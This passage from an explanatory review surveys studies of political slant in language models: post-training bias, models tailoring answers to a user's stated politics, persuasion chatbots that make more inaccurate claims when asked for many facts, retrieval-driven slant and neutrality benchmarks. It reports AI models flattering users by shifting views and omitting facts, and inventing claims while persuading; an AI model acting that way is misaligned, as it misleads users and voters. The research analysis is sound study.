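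The study also compared two Qwen models before and after post-training. Before post-training, both were already more accurate on interventionist findings, but their errors hardly leaned either way, with directional bias scores of −2.0 and +1.9. Afterward, the scores were +9.6 and +16.9, so most of the lean in these two models' errors appeared during post-training. Both are small models from one company, so the result may not hold for others.

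This is the most direct evidence available that models' errors can lean one way when compared with verified answers. But it concerns the direction of an effect, not the size of a statistic, and a model could overestimate the benefits of a minimum wage and still recall the unemployment rate correctly. Supporting intervention is also not the same as supporting Democrats.

### False claims about German parties

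Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, found a political difference in how readily a model corrects its users. They used the positions that German parties had declared on up to 38 issues before the 2024 European election. They asked three models loaded questions that took a false claim for granted, such as whether voters had noticed that the conservative CDU/CSU opposed Ukraine's joining the EU, which the party in fact supported. A good answer would reject the claim.

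They also asked the models directly about each position six times, three times in a form where the correct answer was yes and three where it was no. They counted six correct answers as strong knowledge, four or five as moderate knowledge, two or three as weak knowledge, and none or one as a false belief.

The two smaller models seldom rejected false claims about any party. The third, GPT-4o, rejected them in 60.5% of its answers about the far-right AfD, compared with 39.9% for the left-wing Die Linke and about 26% for both the centre-left SPD and the CDU/CSU. Even where its knowledge was weak, it rejected the claim in all three answers for 25% of the questions about the AfD, compared with 8% for the CDU/CSU and none for the two left-leaning parties. Lachenmaier and colleagues see this as a general tendency to reject claims about the AfD, not an effect of knowledge.

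The published percentages suggest that knowledge explains more than this. The 25% comes from only 24 questions, which cover four of the AfD's positions. Across all levels of knowledge, GPT-4o rejected the false claim every time for about 44% of the AfD questions and 17% of the CDU/CSU ones. But it had strong knowledge for about 69% of the AfD questions and only 26% of the CDU/CSU ones. If it had known the CDU/CSU's positions as well as the AfD's, and its rejection rate at each level of knowledge had stayed the same, the 17% would have risen to about 34%, closing more than half of the gap between the two parties.

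GPT-4o had no false beliefs about the positions of the AfD or the CDU/CSU, but had roughly seven about the SPD's and one about Die Linke's. This too is a small number of cases. The difference may arise because the training data covered some parties' positions more than others', or because some parties' positions are easier to predict.

The study shows that a model can be more accurate about one party and correct falsehoods about it more often, but it does not show that the model's errors favour any party. All the claims were false, so GPT-4o was right to reject them, and it gave users more accurate information about the AfD than about the SPD. Its mistakes about the SPD did not necessarily help or hurt that party. Someone who wrongly thinks that the SPD opposes genetically modified crops may like the party more as a result, or may like it less.

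The study also leaves open whether GPT-4o was checking claims about the AfD or rejecting them regardless of whether they were true. A model that rejected every claim about the party would do very well on false claims and very badly on true ones. The researchers also asked questions built on true claims but did not analyse the answers.

### Errors in the statistics themselves

Tests of chatbots' accuracy on political news usually count errors without sorting them by party. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a test by the company Forum AI in which nearly 36% of answers about elections from four leading chatbots contained at least one factual error. That rate doesn't show whether the errors all favour one party or cancel out.

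Claude Sonnet 3.5 and GPT-4o recalled the unemployment rate so accurately that their default answers could not be as slanted as people's, although the tests were not designed to measure slant.

A large slant on immigration, taxes or defence remains possible, because there are no similar tests for those subjects. Economic growth has been only partly tested. Claude Sonnet 3.5 overstated GDP growth since the 1980s by about 0.3 points on average, which makes whichever party is in power look better. Sorting the errors by president would show whether one party benefited more, but there seems to be no published analysis that does this.

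Sorting errors by the party they favor would not be enough to prove partisan slant, because an uncertain model may give a figure close to the long-run average. Suppose a model's answers about unemployment are drawn toward 6%. It will put the rate too low for January 2009, when it was 7.8%, and too high for December 2016, when it was 4.7%, so it will understate the improvement under Obama. It would also understate the rise in unemployment under George W. Bush. Both errors favor Republicans, but a model could make them without having learned anything partisan.

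The control questions for such a test should therefore cover similar figures that aren't tied to either American party, such as unemployment in other countries where it rose and fell by as much. If the model understates those changes to the same degree, the apparent lean in its American figures comes from imprecise recall.

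## Do the facts change with the politics of the person asking, or the side being argued?

The opinions that models express shift a great deal with the stated politics of the person asking, but there is little evidence on whether the figures they give shift too. In three countries, models told to argue for a candidate made more inaccurate claims for right-leaning candidates than for left-leaning ones.

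### Opinions follow the asker

*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, on three sets of questions that researchers use to measure political leanings. The sets were the Political Compass Test, the Pew Political Typology and 1,540 questions from Pew's American Trends Panel surveys. When given no information about the asker, all six models leaned left on all three sets.

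The researchers then put one sentence before each question: "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." In another version, the asker was a progressive Democrat. On the 500 survey questions that divide the parties most, the models' default answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' answers 70% to 77% of the time. The progressive sentence raised this to between 85% and 93%, and the conservative sentence cut it to between 14% and 43%.

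The paper describes the shift to the right as 8.0 times as large as the shift to the left. This ratio uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how many answers would have to move, and how far along the scale, to turn one set of answers into another. The conservative sentence brought the models' answers 0.081 closer to Republicans', and the progressive one brought them 0.010 closer to Democrats'. The ratio is unstable because the second number is so small, and the shift towards Democrats disappeared when the researchers averaged four answers per question. The difference is smaller when measured as a share of questions, but it is still large and appeared in every model. On that measure, the shift was 28 to 62 percentage points for the conservative sentence and 10 to 17 for the progressive one.

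All of these questions asked for views and had no answer key, so the experiment does not show whether a model would also report a higher unemployment rate to a conservative.

### Do models assume that a liberal researcher is asking?

Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that models by default answer as if the asker wants a left-leaning answer, so telling them the asker is a progressive changes little. To test this, they asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear on the 30 most partisan questions. The models chose the Democratic answer 75% of the time by default, 87% with a sentence identifying the asker as progressive, and 19% with the conservative version. When asked to describe the likely asker, the models mentioned a researcher, pollster, academic or survey analyst in 94% of replies, usually because of the multiple-choice format.

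They also found that the models furthest to the left by default moved furthest to the right when a conservative was asking (a correlation of 0.80). They argue that a model with a fixed ideology would have moved less.

The same results fit a simpler explanation, in which models lean left for some other reason and follow explicit cues. Answers already close to Democrats' can't get much closer. If the conservative sentence moves every model to roughly the same conservative answers, the models that started furthest left will shift the most. The sentence is also ambiguous, because "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" can be read as a request to answer like a conservative Republican. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably explains part of the shift.

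Models' answers about what the asker wants to hear are also weak evidence, since a model may name the answer it would give anyway. When models rated the default asker's politics from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), the average was 3.9, close to the midpoint of 4.

Törnberg and Schimmel ran a more direct test on the same 30 questions by naming an asker who is neither a researcher nor a partisan. The table shows how far each description of the asker moved the models' answers away from those of real Democrats, compared with the default.

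| Asker named in the prompt | Change in distance from Democrats' answers |
|---|---|
| Progressive Democrat | −0.067 |
| Student doing civics homework | −0.008 |
| Retiree filling in a postal survey | +0.032 |
| Ordinary American answering a survey | +0.035 |
| Conservative Republican | +0.469 |

Replacing the researcher with a retiree moved the answers only about 7% as far as the conservative sentence did. If a presumed liberal researcher were the main cause of the default lean, the change should have removed much of it. A postal survey may still suggest a pollster who will read the results, but a student's homework does not, and using homework as the setting made no difference. The experiment is strong evidence that models defer to a stated political identity, but much weaker evidence that deference explains why they lean left when nobody states one.

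### An identity and an opinion have different effects

Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested separately how 13 models respond to a user's political identity and to a user's opinion. They wrote 450 short news events, each with evidence for a left-leaning and a right-leaning position, and asked the models to comment. Some prompts described the user as a member of one of nine groups of American voters identified by Pew. Others included a first-person argument for one side that gave no clue to the writer's identity. Some had both, and some had neither. A panel of three models, two of which were also being tested, scored each comment's stance from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

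Telling a model only the user's identity shifted all 13 models towards the views they associated with that group. But the models that responded most to an identity tended to respond least to an opinion. The gap between Kimi-K2.5's shifts for right-leaning and left-leaning users was 15.8 points for identities and −5.2 for opinions. The negative gap means that it moved away from whatever opinion the user expressed. Llama 3.3 70B had gaps of 4.6 points for identities and 10.3 for opinions. A sycophancy test that used only stated opinions would therefore make Kimi look independent.

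When a user from a group called Committed Conservatives argued for a left-leaning position, Kimi's comments moved 6.9 points to the right, in line with the user's group label rather than their argument.

The shifts here were less lopsided than in Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment. The two models that responded most strongly to identity moved by up to 9.0 points to the right and 7.0 to the left. Events with evidence for both sides may have kept the default comments nearer the centre, so they could shift in either direction. That would support the simpler account of the eightfold ratio, although the two experiments used different models and scoring.

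Fu and colleagues also asked for opinions, but one of their measures partly concerns facts. Language-model judges recorded whether a comment left out one side's facts or arguments while presenting the other's. This happened in 9% of comments by default, 20% when the prompt gave an identity, 28% when it gave an opinion and 39% when it gave both. These percentages are approximate, because the judges' stance scores agreed only moderately with human ratings in a check of 100 responses.

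Leaving out facts can slant an answer that contains no errors. In one of the events, stricter air-quality rules lead to a 22% increase in new renewable energy projects and a 12% rise in manufacturers' compliance costs. A model could give a progressive only the first figure and a conservative only the second. Both figures would match the answer key, so an accuracy test would not detect the slant.

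A chatbot's answers may change with a user's politics even if the user doesn't mention them in the conversation. In a small study of ChatGPT, *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) stored views on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination in the chatbot's memory or custom instructions. They then asked eight questions on other subjects in new conversations, again about outlook rather than statistics. The answers mentioned "economy" and "local" more when the stored views were Republican-style, and "democracy" and "global" more when they were Democratic-style.

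### Do different people get different facts?

In *ConsistencyAI*, Banyas, Sharma and colleagues (2025) had 25 models give five facts on each of 15 topics to 100 invented users, whose ages, jobs and other characteristics reflected the US population. They measured how similar the answers were but did not check whether the facts were true. To compare answers, they used a program that turns each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Two texts with the same meaning score close to 1.

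Answers to different users had an average similarity of 0.856, ranging from 0.672 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.914 for Grok-4. Answers would vary somewhat even for the same user, so the researchers also asked each model one question about genetically modified food 100 times for the same user. For 20 of the 25 models, answers to different users varied more than repeated answers to one user. On a second measure, the overlap in the organisations and other names mentioned, this was true of only 14 models.

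The control covers only one user and one topic, genetically modified food. Answers on that topic were also more consistent than average in the main test, so comparing the control with all 15 topics would exaggerate the effect of the user's background.

Statistics were among the most consistent answers. Figures on the US trade deficit scored highest, at 0.925, followed by crime rates among illegal immigrants, at 0.877. Housing costs scored lowest, at 0.821. This is mildly reassuring, but the measure is poorly suited to catching a slanted number. "Unemployment was 4.7% in December 2016" and "Unemployment was 8% in December 2016" would probably score as nearly identical because they differ by only one figure.

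Some of the differences the researchers found are harmless. Asked whether the border with Mexico was secure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave users under 21 simpler explanations, comparing border documents to a library card. The differences in Qwen3-Max's answers are harder to dismiss. Its answers began with border enforcement for a group with an average age of 39, and with the length of the border for a group with an average age of 21. Both openings were factual, but they introduced the subject differently. The study varied users' demographic backgrounds but not their party, so it cannot show whether Republicans and Democrats receive different facts.

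A better test would ask current models Becker's questions, preceded by Törnberg and Schimmel's opening sentences. If a model gives everyone an unemployment rate of 4.7%, its sycophancy is limited to opinions. If it gives conservatives 9.2%, the broader U-6 rate, its definition of unemployment changes to suit the user. An answer of 8% would be an error in the user's favour.

### Accuracy when a model argues for a candidate

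The evidence about facts is better for prompts that tell the model which side to take. This resembles giving it a partisan persona, except that the model must persuade someone. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested such prompts in a paper published in *Nature* in December 2025. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that, before the 2024 election, 2,306 Americans talked to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. In Canada, the chatbots supported the Liberal Mark Carney or the Conservative Pierre Poilievre, and in Poland the centrist Rafał Trzaskowski or the right-wing Karol Nawrocki. The researchers instructed the chatbots to be respectful and to rely on facts.

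They then rated the accuracy of thousands of the chatbots' statements from 0 to 100. Most were accurate, but chatbots arguing for the right-leaning candidate made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary published with the paper, Vargiu and Nai (2025) call the difference substantial and report that it held across the language models tested.

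However, each side's chatbot selected its own claims, and some subjects are easier to get right than others. If one candidate's chatbot talks mostly about past legislation and the other's talks about crime trends, their accuracy could differ even if the model is equally accurate on each subject whichever side it argues. Asking both chatbots for the same list of figures would remove this problem.

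### Why persuasion and accuracy pull apart

A larger experiment helps explain why advocates make false claims. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. They extracted 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations, and a version of GPT-4o with web search scored each one from 0 to 100. The researchers counted scores above 50 as accurate, and 81% of the claims met that standard.

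The most persuasive instruction told models to give many facts and a lot of evidence. It moved opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. It also made the most persuasive models less accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under this instruction and 78% under the others. That version also made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation under this instruction, and fewer than 10 otherwise. This works out to roughly 16 accurate and 10 inaccurate claims per conversation, instead of about 8 and 2.

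One training method had a similar effect. The researchers trained a model to predict which reply would change a user's mind most, then used it to select replies from open models. This made the open models 2.3 points more persuasive and reduced their share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Another method, training models to copy successful conversations, raised accuracy by 4.9 points but did not make the models clearly more persuasive.

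The falsehoods do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to invent information, its accuracy fell slightly, but it became no more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on both experiments, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that a model asked for enough facts will "run out of good ones" and then give worse ones.

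### Why the right-leaning advocates were less accurate

Hackenburg and colleagues balanced their issues politically, but their main results compare models and instructions rather than the two sides, so they can't explain the left-right difference Lin reported. Vargiu and Nai suggest that the models' knowledge is uneven, so persuasion exploits the gaps.

This could combine with Rand's explanation as follows. Suppose a model can recall 12 sound claims for one candidate and 8 for the other, and the conversation calls for 15. If it invents the rest, 80% of its claims for the first candidate will be accurate and 53% for the second. If the conversation needed only 8 claims, both sides could be fully accurate. If so, the difference in accuracy should shrink when the researchers ask for fewer facts, which would be easy to test.

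There are several possible reasons why the chatbots made fewer accurate claims when arguing for right-leaning candidates. The training text might contain fewer accurate arguments for these candidates, or post-training might have made the model worse at arguing for them. The candidates themselves may also have differed in accuracy, since a chatbot that faithfully repeats a campaign's arguments will repeat its false claims too. None of these explanations would show that the model's default answers to factual questions lean left.

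The models that checked the claims could also be slanted. According to *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary on the two experiments, Lin's team and Hackenburg's checked claims in much the same way, with models that search the web. If such a model relies more on left-leaning sources, it will rate right-leaning claims as less accurate than they are.

Hackenburg and colleagues compared some of their checker's scores with those of professional fact-checkers and found a correlation of 0.84. This is good evidence that the checker can separate true claims from false ones, but correlation is a poor test for slant. If a checker agreed perfectly with the professionals except that it scored every right-leaning claim 10 points too low, the correlation would still be about 0.99, assuming half the claims were right-leaning and scores had a standard deviation of 30 points. To detect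 slant, researchers would have to measure the average difference between the checker's scores and the professionals' scores separately for each side's claims. They would also need professionals whom both sides trust.

### Slant from the sources a model can search

A chatbot that searches the web can give slanted answers even if its training introduced no slant. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) describes two fact-checking chatbots built from the same model, GPT-5.1. One could search only left-leaning news sites and the other only right-leaning ones, although both also had to cite independent fact-checkers such as Snopes where possible. In two experiments with 705 Americans, the chatbots judged political headlines, half true and half false, with equal numbers favourable to each party.

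| Chatbot | False headlines labelled correctly | True headlines labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 90–91% | 88–91% |
| Right-leaning | 85–91% | 80–86% |

The ranges cover the two experiments. Both chatbots were usually correct, but the right-leaning one did worse, mainly on true headlines. Some of those failures may have come from gaps in coverage, because the chatbots could answer "unverifiable" if their permitted sites had not reported a story.

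He and colleagues attribute each chatbot's accuracy partly to its sources. But they also told one chatbot to reflect a left-leaning outlook and the other a right-leaning one, and this instruction alone might have made the right-leaning chatbot more reluctant to accept true stories from the mainstream press. The experiment therefore does not show how much of the difference came from retrieval, the step in which a program finds documents and adds them to the model's prompt. The results also combine headlines that suit each party, so they show that the right-leaning chatbot was less accurate but not whether its mistakes favoured the right.

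The extra mistakes affected users' trust. Trust in a chatbot rose by about one point on a five-point scale when it correctly called a headline true, and fell by about as much when it wrongly called a true headline false. In the second experiment, 89% of liberals and 64% of conservatives chose the chatbot on their own side, so users may select a slant themselves.

Retrieval can change an answer because a model predicts its reply from everything in the prompt, including the pages a search has added. Suppose someone asks how high unemployment was at the end of Obama's presidency. The same model is likely to answer 9.2% if the search returns articles that call that the "real" rate, and 4.7% if it returns the Bureau of Labor Statistics' monthly report. An operator can cause this difference by choosing which sites to allow, and a search engine can cause it by how it ranks results. A user's wording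 can also cause it, since a question about Obama's "hidden unemployment" will find different pages from a neutral one.

Political complaints about chatbots often concern the news sources they use. The conservative Media Research Center, for example, told Fox News that it had studied whether people should rely on chatbots for news and found the results discouraging. Critics quoted in the same report say that chatbots depend on left-wing media. Counting the outlets that chatbots cite could test that claim, but it would not show that the figures taken from those outlets are wrong, since left-leaning and right-leaning newspapers may both print the official unemployment rate.

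Researchers could separate the effect of sources from that of the model by giving one model the same neutral instruction and changing only the sites it can search. They could then repeat the questions with search turned off, and again with ideological instructions and unrestricted search. They would need to save the pages from each search, because the same query may return different pages a week later.

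## What can accuracy on checkable figures show about political neutrality?

If a model always gives the official figure when asked for it, its answers to that question cannot favour either party. For example, it cannot overstate unemployment under Obama, as Republicans tend to. Even imperfect accuracy limits the size of any slant. If a model's normalised errors on a list of questions never exceed 2%, its average lean towards either party's story cannot exceed 2%. By comparison, the gap between human partisans in Becker's study averaged 33 points.

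This argument covers only the questions researchers asked, in the form they asked them. A model that recalls the unemployment rate almost exactly, as Claude Sonnet 3.5 did, may still be wrong about immigration. It may also change its answer when the user mentions a party. Many people also ask broader questions, such as how the economy did under a president, which leave the model to choose which figures to mention, what to compare them with and whom to credit. Every figure in the answer can be correct whichever choices the model makes.

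### Accurate answers that favour opposite parties

People who agree on the facts can still disagree along party lines about who is responsible for them. Martin Bisgaard's *How Getting the Facts Right Can Fuel Partisan Motivated Reasoning* (2019) describes four randomised experiments in the United States and Denmark in which participants saw either good or bad news about economic growth. Supporters of different parties changed their view of the economy in the same way, but then credited their own party for good news and blamed others for bad news.

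Bisgaard also gave participants credible arguments for and against holding the government responsible, but these did little to reduce the bias. People found the same argument more or less persuasive depending on whether the economic news was good or bad. When he asked open-ended questions that did not mention the president or the government, participants came up with suitable arguments about responsibility on their own.

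These experiments tested people, not language models, but they show a partisan bias that a test of factual accuracy would miss. A model trained on what such people write could learn the correct growth figures and also a habit of crediting one party for them.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot what the job market was like under Obama. It could answer, "Unemployment fell from 7.8% when Obama took office to 4.7% in December 2016, as his policies pulled the economy out of a deep recession." Or it could say, "In December 2016, after nearly eight years of Obama, 7.5 million Americans were unemployed and another 5.6 million were stuck in part-time work. The broader U-6 rate was 9.2%."

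Both answers are invented, but all their figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, so both would get full marks on a test that checked each number. The first answer favours Democrats. It starts the comparison during a recession, which makes the improvement look large, and it credits Obama's policies, which unemployment rates alone can't confirm as the cause. The second favours Republicans by using a broader measure and giving no earlier figure, so the reader can't tell whether the job market had got better or worse.

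Neither answer proves that the model is slanted, because it might describe every president the same way. To test for slant, researchers would have to ask the same open question about presidents of both parties and record which statistics the model mentions. If it mentioned the U-6 rate in 60% of its answers about Democratic presidents and 10% of those about Republicans, that would be evidence of slant. If it did so in 60% of answers about both, its answers would be pessimistic but not slanted toward either party.

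Real presidents inherit different economies, which could justify some differences in the answers. A cleaner test would use the same unemployment figures each time and change only the party in office, as Roush and Sood did with people. The researchers could then compare, for each party, how often the model called the change in unemployment an improvement and how often it credited the president.

### How the choice of facts changes the result

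Even when a test covers only checkable facts, its result depends on which facts the researchers include. Suppose a test has ten questions, each with one answer that Democrats would like and one that Republicans would like, and the answer Democrats would like is correct on eight of them. That is the same proportion as on the five partisan questions in Becker's study.

A model that is always right will give the Democratic answer 80% of the time. Researchers who measure slant by counting how often a model sides with each party will call it partisan. A model that gives each party's answer five times will look neutral, but it can be right on seven questions at most. If *s* is the share of questions on which the truth suits Democrats,

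highest possible accuracy with an even split = 1 − |*s* − 0.5|.

If *s* is 0.8, the limit is 70%. A model can be both fully accurate and evenly split only if *s* is 0.5. At any other value, a developer who trained a model to agree with each party equally often on this test would be training it to make mistakes.

Scoring the two kinds of question separately avoids this. The accurate model gets 100% on both. The evenly split model can at best get both of the questions that suit Republicans right, but only five of the eight that suit Democrats. All three of its errors favour Republicans, so it is slanted even though it looked neutral. But two questions are too few to measure accuracy on facts that suit Republicans, since one mistake would lower the score from 100% to 50%.

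A list of questions balanced between the parties may not resemble what people ask, so researchers could also draw questions from real conversations. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 Claude conversations from one week, in which about 5.75% of US conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues. Questions sampled from such conversations would show how often users receive slanted figures, while a balanced list would show whether the model is equally reliable on facts unfavorable to each party. Both tests are useful because a model could do well on one and badly on the other.

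### Does training for truthfulness produce a left-leaning model?

Developers who want a model to be both accurate and neutral may find that training for one affects the other. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* using reward models, which score a model's answers during post-training. The reward models they used are small and old by current standards.

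To measure political lean, the researchers had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 13,855 pairs of statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning view on the same subject. They first tested three existing reward models, which other developers had trained on human preferences. All three scored left-leaning statements higher on average, and the lean was stronger in larger models. The models also differed in their training data and methods, so size may not have been the cause.

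Fulay and colleagues then trained their own reward models to prefer true statements to false ones. They trained models with 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters on each of four datasets, which covered scientific facts, claims based on Wikipedia, questions that invite common misconceptions, and simple facts written by other language models. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the trained model scored left-leaning statements higher than right-leaning ones. The lean usually grew with size here too, and this is better evidence about the effect of size because these models came from one family.

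There are several possible explanations, but explicit political content favouring the left is unlikely to be the main one. Fulay and colleagues searched the datasets for such content, found it in about 2% of one and less than 1% of the others, and removed what they found before training.

The lean could also come from style. If false statements and right-leaning statements both used words such as "not" more often, a reward model could learn to penalize the word instead of the falsehood. The researchers tested this with a much simpler program that used only sequences of up to three words. It showed a similar lean when trained on the simple facts written by language models, but not when trained on the other three datasets, so style may explain part of the result.

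That check covers only simple patterns of words, and the political statements may differ in subtler ways. In one published pair, the left-leaning statement is that investment in clean energy will create jobs and lead to a more sustainable future, and the right-leaning one is that subsidies distort the market and waste taxpayers' money. A reward model that scored hopeful statements above complaints would score the first higher even if it had no slant on energy policy. Fulay and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out a systematic difference in style between the two sides' statements.

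The lean might also reflect a real correlation between truth and left-leaning views in the models' training text. For example, the models might have learned that people who accept the scientific evidence on climate change also tend to favour other left-leaning policies. But this would not make those policies right. Many of the statements are about what the government should do, which can't be checked against facts alone. The paper does not establish what caused the lean.

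The results also varied by topic, so the choice of test questions matters. The existing reward models scored right-leaning statements on climate change roughly 1.4 points lower than left-leaning ones, but scored right-leaning statements on taxes higher by about 0.1 points. Each of these differences is the overall lean plus the figure for that topic.

The experiment suggests that training a reward model only on uncontroversial facts could still change how it scores political opinions. It cannot show that truthful chatbots give slanted figures, because none of the reward models generated answers or statistics.

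### What official and company standards test

The US government and two leading AI companies have published standards for political neutrality. None of these standards includes a test of whether a model states political statistics correctly.

| Standard | How it assesses neutrality | What it requires on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, July 2025 | States a principle, with no test | Truthful answers to factual questions |
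| Budget office guidance, December 2025 | Vendors' documents and, if an agency wants them, bias evaluations | Agencies may request benchmark scores |
| Energy Department contract clause, May 2026 | Vendors' tests for bias, including paired prompts | Each solicitation should set a minimum |
| OpenAI's evaluation, October 2025 | Scores for five kinds of bias | No score for accuracy |
| Anthropic's evaluation, November 2025 | Compares answers to opposing requests | No score for accuracy |

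President Trump's executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), applies to language models that federal agencies buy. Its "truth-seeking" principle requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Its "ideological neutrality" principle requires them to be nonpartisan and not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas". Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

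The order therefore treats accuracy and neutrality as separate requirements, and a model could meet one without the other. It does not settle which figure is truthful when people dispute an official statistic, as Trump did with the job figures nine days after signing the order.

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), issued by Russell Vought, the director of the Office of Management and Budget, tells agencies how to apply the order. Agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, a technical summary of the model or its data, guidance for users and a way to report outputs that break the principles. They may also ask for bias test results and benchmark scores, which can cover accuracy. The guidance sets no passing score, and it expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

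The Department of Energy's acquisition letter of the same title (2026) turns the principles into a contract clause. Unless a user asks for a particular perspective, a model's answers must not promote or disadvantage any political party, and must not intentionally embed "partisan framing" when responding to ordinary requests for information. The clause comes closer than the other government documents to covering the two answers about Obama's job market. Its ban on promoting a party does not depend on intent, so it could cover a model that had learned by accident to describe one party's record more favorably. But the clause gives no method for judging whether an accurate answer disadvantages a party.

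OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts, five on each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 graded the answers for dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's slant, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than another, and refusing without good reason. Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower scores mean less bias. Among the older models, o3 scored 0.138 and GPT-4o scored 0.107. OpenAI reports that GPT-5 reduced bias by about 30%.

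One-sided coverage is the only one of the five kinds of bias in OpenAI's test that directly concerns which facts a model chooses. The other four mostly concern how the model treats the user or presents its own opinions. Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, argues that OpenAI's paper shows something different from what its language about objectivity suggests. OpenAI does note that framing and selective evidence can create bias "even when individual facts are correct". It left web search out of the test, so the results don't cover slant from the sources a chatbot finds.

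Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tests models on 150 topics with 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing sides, such as one to argue for Democratic healthcare policy and one to argue for the Republican alternative. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers on whether the model helped both sides equally, whether it acknowledged opposing views and whether it refused. On the main measure, even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%.

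The even-handedness score reflects whether the evidence for both sides is equally strong, but not whether it is correct, so a model that invented equally convincing statistics for each party could score well. Anthropic lists factual accuracy among the behaviours it wants from Claude, but accuracy is not one of the three things this test measures.

Even-handedness can also conflict with accuracy. The official unemployment rate fell during Obama's presidency, so a model should give stronger evidence when asked to argue that it fell than when asked to argue that it rose. The conflict is less of a problem for requests about healthcare policy, where people disagree about values as well as facts. But a test of checkable claims should score a model higher for treating true and false claims differently.

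The choice of grader makes fairly little difference, at least between these two companies' models. When GPT-5 regraded a sample of the answers, it agreed with Claude about even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that in some of the disagreements, GPT-5 passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

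Anthropic's reported scores have since risen towards the maximum. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), published in April, gives 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published in September, describes it as slightly more even-handed on political prompts than Opus 5. Anthropic reported 99% for its three Claude 5.5 models in October, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026).

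The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run news site, could not find how many pairs Anthropic's test used or which model graded them. It ran its own test with 36 pairs and an outside grader, which judged two of the Claude models even-handed on 34 to 36 of them. Scoring 34 out of 36 is 94%, but with so few pairs the true rate could plausibly be from about 82% to 98%. The site's test is therefore weak evidence for or against Anthropic's 99%.

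Anthropic's April update also reports a test in which Opus 4.7 searched the web 92% of the time when asked about the midterms, and Sonnet 4.6 did so 95% of the time. The test measured how often the models looked for current information, not how often they answered correctly. Correct answers matter to many users. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that most people who discussed the midterms with Claude wanted information, such as how to register or where candidates stood.

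### Slant as users see it

Another approach is to ask the public. *AI's Political Architecture*, a late 2025 essay by the political scientist Andrew Hall, describes a survey he conducted with Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer. They collected models' answers to contentious questions, such as whether the United States should abolish the death penalty, and asked a representative sample of Americans whether each answer was slanted and in which direction.

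On average, respondents saw a noticeable left-wing slant in every major model except Gemini. They rated Grok furthest left, even though its owner, Elon Musk, often criticises "woke" AI. Republicans saw more left-wing slant than Democrats did, but Democrats also saw it in three of the five models for which Hall gives results by party. Supporters of each party rated answers slanted towards their party more highly than the other party's supporters did. But Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest ratings to answers that respondents had judged unslanted.

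Hall argues that companies should not rely on their own models to detect bias, partly because the public is unlikely to trust the results. His team also found that models' judgments of slant often differed from people's. An outside survey avoids both problems, but it measures perception. Because the researchers deliberately chose questions with no right answer, their survey cannot show whether the models people saw as left-leaning also got facts wrong.

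Hall distinguishes neutrality from truth. He thinks models should present several perspectives when the evidence is mixed or a question depends on values, but should state the answer plainly when the evidence is overwhelming. Gemini failed to do so in February 2024, when someone asked whether Hitler or Musk's memes had harmed society more. It replied that both were bad and that each person had to decide.

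Judging neutrality by perceived slant could reward errors on political statistics. Unemployment was 4.7% at the end of Obama's presidency, but a Republican who distrusts the Bureau of Labor Statistics may see that figure as a Democratic talking point. If Democrats believe the rate was 6% and Republicans believe it was 8%, both might see an answer of 7% as a fair compromise, even though it is almost 50% too high.
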